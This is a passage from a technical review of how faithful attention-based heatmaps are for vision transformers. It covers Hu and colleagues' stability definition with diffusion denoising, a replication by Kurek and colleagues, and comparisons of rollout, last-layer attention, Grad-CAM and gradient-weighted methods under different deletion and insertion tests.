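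Hu and colleagues define a ViT as faithful if any sufficiently small change to the image leaves both the set of patches with the most attention and the predicted probabilities nearly the same. They measure the overlap between the top patches before and after the change. If 15 of the top 20 patches are still in the top 20 afterwards, the overlap is 0.75.

To make a model meet this definition, they add random noise to the image, then remove it with a diffusion model, which is a network trained to clean up noisy pictures. The cleaned image goes to the ViT. This process is supposed to remove the attacker's changes. Under attack, heatmaps made with Chefer and colleagues' method matched hand-drawn outlines on 76% of pixels with the cleaning and 73% without it, compared with 67% for rollout and 65% for last-layer attention. Their results table also lists a different classification accuracy for each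 heatmap method, which is odd because drawing a heatmap does not change the prediction.

Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated part of the work without access to the final code. They confirmed the general trend, with 77% after cleaning and 73% before. For plain attention, the benefit depended on the model:

| Heatmap under attack | ViT, without and with cleaning | DeiT, without and with cleaning |
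|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 64%, 67% | 66%, 60% |
| Rollout | 72%, 76% | 68%, 67% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 73%, 77% | 68%, 79% |

Cleaning also made some runs take more than ten times as long, which removes the main practical advantage of an attention map. Kurek and colleagues found a counterexample to one of the original theorems, but could repair the theorem by slightly changing its condition. They thought the published proof of another theorem, about how much noise is enough, was insufficient. They also object to the word "faithful", because the definition is mostly about stability, and would call the result a "robust ViT".

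The objection is right, because nothing in the definition requires the highlighted patches to affect the output. A model that used the same attention weights for every image, like the altered BERT of Hassid and colleagues, would have a perfect overlap of 1 under any attack. If its predictions were also stable, it would count as faithful, even though its attention map could not explain why it classified two images differently.

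If an attack changes a model's prediction from "dog" to "cat", the model has probably begun to use different evidence, and a map that still showed the old evidence would be wrong. A change in the attention map therefore suggests that the map is unfaithful only if the model still relies on the same evidence. The results from Hu and colleagues do show that the model is fragile, which matters to anyone who relies on its maps or predictions.

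Nishankar and colleagues attribute rollout's stability to its nearly flat maps, which leave little room for change. A flat map can still be informative, because adding the same amount to every patch makes a map flatter without changing which patches rank highest. RISE's maps were even flatter than rollout's and almost as stable, yet RISE had the best faithfulness estimate on ViT-B/16. The problem with rollout's maps is their ranking of patches, which did poorly in this benchmark.

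Stability scores also depend on the software. Grad-CAM's sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main benchmark and 0.27 when Nishankar and colleagues used their own minimal version of the method on 100 images.

### Which results hold up when the test changes

The best-supported result is that attention maps contain some information about which patches matter. Last-layer attention beat a random order on both deletion and insertion in tests by Covert and colleagues and in an MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues. Last-layer attention also had a positive SaCo score with 5, 10 and 20 groups. The evidence for rollout is more mixed, because it usually beat a random order on deletion but did not on insertion in the tests by Covert and colleagues.

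Combining attention with the gradient of the class score also helps under several protocols, whether researchers replace pixels or mask attention, and whether they remove patches cumulatively or one group at a time. The size of the benefit varies widely. The combination more than doubled the SaCo score of last-layer attention, but on the photographs used by Covert and colleagues, the method of Chefer and colleagues was only 0.014 better than last-layer attention on deletion, which is within the margin of error.

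It is still unclear whether Grad-CAM is better than plain attention. It beat attention in the MRI study, scored lower than attention on SaCo, and did worse than a random order on the insertion test with the photographs Covert and colleagues used. Researchers also adapt Grad-CAM to ViTs in different ways, so these results aren't all for the same method.

The ranking of the two plain attention maps, rollout and last-layer attention, also changes between studies. Rollout did better in tests by Chefer et al., Jia et al. and Wu et al., which all replaced pixels in models that had not been trained with missing patches. Covert et al. and Poolpol et al. masked attention instead. Last-layer attention did better in Covert et al.'s tests and about as well as rollout in Poolpol et al.'s. The removal method may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and images. Scoring both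 maps on the same model with both kinds of removal would show whether the removal method is responsible.
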